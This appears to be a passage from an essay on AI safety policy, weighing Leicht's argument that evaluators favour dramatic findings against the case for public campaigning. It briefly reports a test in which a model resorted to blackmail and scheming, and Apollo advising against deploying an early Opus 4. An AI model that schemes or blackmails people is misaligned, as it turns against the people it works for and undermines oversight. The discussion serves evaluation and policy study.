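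Leicht argues that safety advocates drew themselves into partisan conflict by seeking binding rules too early. In Europe, they joined a broad coalition to save the AI Act and became associated with everything else in it. In California, SB 1047 failed in 2024 and left behind an organised opposition that he expected to be more effective next time. The fight may have hardened that opposition, but the following year California still passed SB 53, a narrower law that relied more on transparency and less on restrictions.

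### Why evaluators might prefer dramatic results

An evaluator who needs funding and attention has a reason to look for alarming behaviour. Leicht distinguishes what a model *can* do from what it is *likely* to do. One striking example is enough to show that a model can do something, and it makes a good headline. Measuring how often the model does it takes more work, and a 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate.

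Testing a model more times makes a striking example easier to find. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, an evaluator has a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour in ten runs, 63% in 100 runs and over 99% in 500. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model and only one report misbehaviour, because the other ran fewer tests. Readers need to know the rate and the number of runs.

People also interpret the same result differently depending on what they already believe. After the blackmail experiment, people worried about AI pointed to the model's scheming, while sceptics pointed out that the testers had set up the scene to make it scheme. Leicht thinks legislators will struggle to agree on a legal threshold for scheming while tests leave so much room for interpretation, and he would like evaluators to give more weight to how models behave when testers haven't set them up to scheme.

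Leicht's last concern is that people get used to alarming results when nothing follows from them. If evaluators raise concerns about a model, the developer releases it anyway and no disaster occurs, sceptics can cite that model when the next warning comes. His example was o1, then a new OpenAI model. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove the concern was mistaken, because safeguards may have worked or the evaluators may have been describing a trend. But the public can't tell which is true unless the evaluators said so in advance.

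Leicht proposes that every evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release" to "release with no limitations", and state whether it concerns the current model or future ones. Evaluators sometimes make such recommendations already. Apollo Research, for example, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Opus 4. Regular recommendations could make evaluators look more like campaigners, so Leicht suggests that another body could draw conclusions from their results.

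It is unclear how far these incentives distort published evaluations. Leicht makes an argument but does not count results. The research on medical press releases has not consistently found that exaggeration wins more coverage, and reporters widely covered METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. Evaluators also have reputations to protect among specialists, who can check their methods. A public register of planned tests would show whether evaluators publish dull results as readily as dramatic ones.

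### More findings or more campaigning

Some people in AI safety doubt that further findings will change policy unless campaigners organise around them. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and organised interests decide the outcome, and technology companies have far more lobbying power than safety groups. They conclude that some kind of public movement is necessary. Other campaigners point out that developers have not yet adopted many safety measures that researchers already recommend, so another paper recommending them would achieve little. They also think that officials need to hear a message several times, from people they trust, before they act on it. The Belfer Center counted one binding action from 211 adverse findings, which supports their view that evidence alone rarely leads governments to act.

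The case for research is strongest when someone can act on a finding without a political fight. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported within one business day, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme a day after Anthropic published its attack. Leicht credits government AI safety institutes with building expertise and trust while mostly staying out of partisan conflict. He would have used the political opportunity after ChatGPT's release to strengthen them, so that their advice would be influential once the dangers became more concrete.

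Campaigners reply that a crisis leaves no time to build trust, and that officials will turn to whoever they already know. Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents first. Much of the dispute therefore depends on predicting whether harm will grow gradually. If it does, advocates can wait for better evidence and a more receptive public, but otherwise they could miss their only chance by waiting.

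Campaigning also has modest effects on each person it reaches. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) tested long, personal conversations about immigration. The conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. Campaigners may see this small effect as a reason to repeat their message, though sceptics may doubt that repetition will be enough.

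An experiment could test whether findings and campaigning need each other. Researchers would randomly assign legislators to receive a new safety finding, a visit from campaigners, both or neither, and then record who took a specific action, such as sponsoring a bill. The extra effect of combining the two is:

extra effect = both − finding only − campaign only + neither

Suppose that 2% of legislators act when they receive neither a research finding nor a campaign visit, 3% act with the finding alone, 8% with the visit alone and 15% with both. The finding adds one percentage point without a visit and seven with one, a difference of six points. Campaigners would then be right that findings need organised support, and researchers would also be right that the campaign worked much better when it had something new to show.
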